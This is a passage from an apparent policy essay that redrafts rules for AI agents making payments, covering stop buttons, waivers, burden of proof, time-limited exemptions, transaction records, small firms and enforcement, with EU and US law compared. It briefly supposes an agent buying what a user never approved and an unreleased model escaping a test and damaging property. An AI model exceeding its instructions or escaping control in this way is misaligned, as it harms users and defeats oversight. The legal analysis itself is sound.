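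Voiding a term does not penalise the company, and customers who read the term may believe it. OpenAI disclaims all warranties for test versions of its services "Except to the extent prohibited by law", a common phrase that is no help to users who don't already know the law. California's rules on credit services, meaning firms that offer to repair people's credit records or find them loans, address this by making it a violation to try to get a customer to waive their rights, as Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1789.19* shows. However, a small firm can break such a rule by copying a template, so a warning for a first offence would probably be enough.

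A company could also leave the right intact but refuse to serve anyone who insists on it. The 1978 US law on electronic payments addresses this problem. It bans waivers, in a section reproduced in GovInfo's *Waiver of rights* (2024), and another section, also on GovInfo, forbids lenders from making automatic repayment a condition of credit. Lenders may still offer a lower interest rate to people who agree to it, so borrowers face some pressure. For a safety duty, clause 3 is stricter because it also forbids giving worse service to people who insist on the right.

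These laws still leave people free to ignore a right or settle a claim. California's privacy law lets consumers decide not to use their rights, and the American payments law allows a waiver in the settlement of a dispute. A 2019 EU directive on digital products, quoted in Better Regulation's *Article 22 Mandatory nature*, invalidates terms that harm the consumer only if the consumer agreed to them before reporting the fault. People can therefore give up a claim once they know what went wrong, but not in advance. Marta can choose never to use the stop button, and she can accept €3,000 to settle a complaint about the car.

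The words about the chosen law close another gap, since Article 25 of the Consumer Rights Directive applies only if the law of an EU country governs the contract. An older directive on selling financial services at a distance, in force until June 2026, covered contracts under non-EU law too. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Imperative nature of this Directive's provisions* says that consumers could not lose protection through the choice of a non-EU law if the contract had a close link with the EU. The choice of law matters mainly if Marta sues, because a regulator that enforces a public duty does not depend on the contract.

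### Clause 4: necessity that the company must prove

> 4. The regulator may exempt a type of payment if the company proves that the payment cannot work with a stop function. The regulator judges this by what users need, not by how the company describes its service.

Clause 4 follows the "objectively indispensable" test from the Meta case and would stop a company from citing its own terms as Meta did. The European Commission's test for Article 22 is looser, and EDRi criticises it as a significant expansion of companies' discretion.

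Probably few exemptions would pass this test. An agent that pays websites a fraction of a cent per page makes far too many payments for anyone to check, but a person can still switch the agent off. A better candidate for an exemption is an agent that sells one currency to buy another. If someone stops it halfway, the user may be left with the wrong currency while prices move, so the regulator could allow it to complete both trades.

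The burden of proof decides many cases, because only the company knows how its system works. California's rules on credit services require the party that claims "an exemption or an exception from a definition" to prove it. The part about definitions is the more valuable one. If New York City's hiring law had the same rule, an employer in a dispute would have to prove that the law did not cover its software.

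The Product Liability Directive also makes a company prove any exemption it claims. If the company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the company can rebut that presumption.

The drawback is that some innocent companies will lose because they kept poor records and cannot prove their case. Good records cost money, and courts would also have to protect trade secrets, as the Directive requires.

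### Clause 5: a public register and an end date

> 5. An exemption starts when the regulator publishes it in a public register. It ends after two years unless the regulator renews it.

Companies decide for themselves whether they qualify for the contract exemption in Article 22 or the AI Act's exemption for harmless systems, whereas under clause 5 the regulator decides first.

Regulators already set time limits on exemptions. In February 2020 the American road safety regulator let the company Nuro build up to 5,000 driverless delivery vehicles over two years without some required equipment, such as mirrors. The AI Act also lets authorities allow a high-risk system onto the market before it has passed its checks, for reasons such as protecting life and health, but only "for a limited period".

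EU law can also require a government to justify an exception before introducing it. Under the Product Liability Directive, companies can avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the science of the time. A government that wants to introduce a rule removing this defence for certain products must notify the Commission, justify the rule and generally wait six months. By contrast, a provider that decides its listed AI system is harmless does not have to wait.

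Approval can take a long time, and Nuro waited more than a year. If 500 companies applied under clause 5 and each application took officials 40 hours, the work would occupy about twelve people for a year, and renewals would occupy about six in each later year. Twelve people is about a third of the staff that the Commission was adding to its AI Office this summer for all its enforcement. The regulator could reduce the work by exempting a whole type of payment at once, but it would then look less closely at each company.

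End dates keep exemptions from continuing indefinitely after the reasons for them are gone. They might also help with scope limits that go out of date, such as California's threshold for computing power.

But an exemption can outlast its end date if the renewal procedure allows it. The EU bans lead and other hazardous substances in electronics and grants exemptions that expire. If a company applies for renewal in time, the exemption continues until the Commission decides. Some exemptions for lead that were due to end in July 2021 lasted about four years longer for this reason. Under clause 5 the exemption would end on time, so some companies would lose it because of the regulator's delays. A single six-month extension might be a fair compromise.

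### Clause 6: records that every operator owes

> 6. Whether or not an exemption applies, the company must record what the user asked for and what the agent did, give the user this record on request, and let the user contest a payment before a person.

Companies argue about the definition under Article 22, and they would gain less from doing so if the basic safeguards applied everywhere. Article 86 of the AI Act takes a step in this direction by giving people a right to an explanation of a serious decision taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if a human took it. Once the rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027, Marta could ask what part the software played in her loan refusal even though an officer had clicked "confirm", but she still could not demand a new review.

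For payments, the most important safeguard is a record of what the customer authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. The AI company is in a much better position to keep that record.

Google's payment protocol records what each participant saw, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that this does not help when the agent buys something the user never approved. Wagman makes a similar point about signed instructions: they can prove what a user authorised, but not that the agent understood the instructions. Clause 6 therefore adds the right to contest a payment, and a court could presume that an agent exceeded its instructions if the company cannot produce the record.

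The record is also a privacy risk, since it contains everything a person has asked an agent to buy. The law would need to limit how long companies may keep it, and that limit has to be longer than the time people have to complain.

### The value of choice

Wagman thinks that approval for every purchase "will not last, and it shouldn't", because an agent that keeps asking is only a faster checkout button. The argument is convincing, and the redraft does not require such approval. Users could switch it off and instead give instructions of the kind Wagman recommends, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

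Users could not switch off the ability to stop the agent. A user who never wants to stop it loses almost nothing by having a stop button. The company's power to halt every agent does limit users' freedom somewhat, because a false alarm could interrupt an urgent purchase, such as concert tickets. Legislators could limit that power to emergencies and require the company to report each use.

Some lawyers want to prohibit a few extremely harmful uses of data even when the person consents. *Making Simplification and Improvement Come True* (Wendehorst, 2026), a paper for the European Law Institute, a law reform association, repeats the institute's earlier proposal for a list of such uses. It also recommends a new contract exemption for sensitive data, because companies now have to ask for explicit consent too often in everyday business. The combination makes sense if the list is good, but a harmful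 use of sensitive data missing from the list would be easier to justify than it is today.

### Small firms

The institute also proposed lighter data protection duties for small firms that do not engage in high-risk processing. That condition matters because a start-up with three employees can operate an agent that moves millions.

The Product Liability Directive has a cleverer solution, which relieves small firms at the larger company's expense without reducing the victim's compensation. Suppose a small software firm sells a component to a large manufacturer, and the component injures someone. The manufacturer must compensate the victim and could normally claim the money back from the small firm, but the two may agree beforehand that it will not. Small firms may still be worse off in other ways, because the manufacturer may charge for this agreement or prefer a larger supplier.

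An AI law could copy this. A small firm that builds a shopping service on a large provider's agent could pay the provider to supply the stop function and the overnight staff. The user could hold either company responsible, and the contract would decide only which of them finally pays.

### Getting round the definitions

None of these clauses stops a company from arguing that the law does not cover its product. The American payments law forbids waivers, but its definition of an unauthorised transfer generally leaves out transfers by someone to whom the customer gave access to the account. A bank could argue that this exception covers Marta's agent. If the bank were right, she would lose the protection without having waived anything.

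The Product Liability Directive has a similar gap, because Article 11 exempts a manufacturer that proves it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A developer may be able to rely on this exemption if an unreleased model escapes from a test and damages someone's property.

The redraft makes this kind of evasion harder but not impossible. Clause 1 would cover an escaped agent only if the company was operating it for other people, so a legislator who wants to include tests has to add them explicitly. "Money" would need to include vouchers, cryptocurrency and anything else easily exchanged for it. The law should also place the burden of proof on any company that claims to be outside a definition, as California does for credit services, and let the regulator add new types of agent without a new law. The risk of that last power is that companies could be covered at short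 notice.

### If nobody enforces it

Even a perfectly drafted duty would fail, as New York's hiring law did, if the authority waited for complaints.

But some duties are easier to check than others. An inspector who wants to know whether a loan officer really considered Marta's file needs the bank's records and probably interviews. To check whether a stop function works, an inspector can open 200 ordinary accounts, let the agents start small payments and press the button. Legislators should therefore prefer duties whose results an outsider can test. Ordinary accounts would not work for testing the company's own emergency stop, which the regulator would have to see in a supervised drill.

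Liability can partly enforce a duty without a regulator. Wagman describes how the card industry shifted certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever party had not adopted chip technology, which gave companies a strong reason to upgrade. A legislator could similarly make the operator of an agent without a working stop function pay for every disputed payment, unless the operator proves that a working one would have made no difference.

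The card companies agreed on their rule among themselves. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing standards for AI agents will do the same, because each would prefer someone else to bear the loss.
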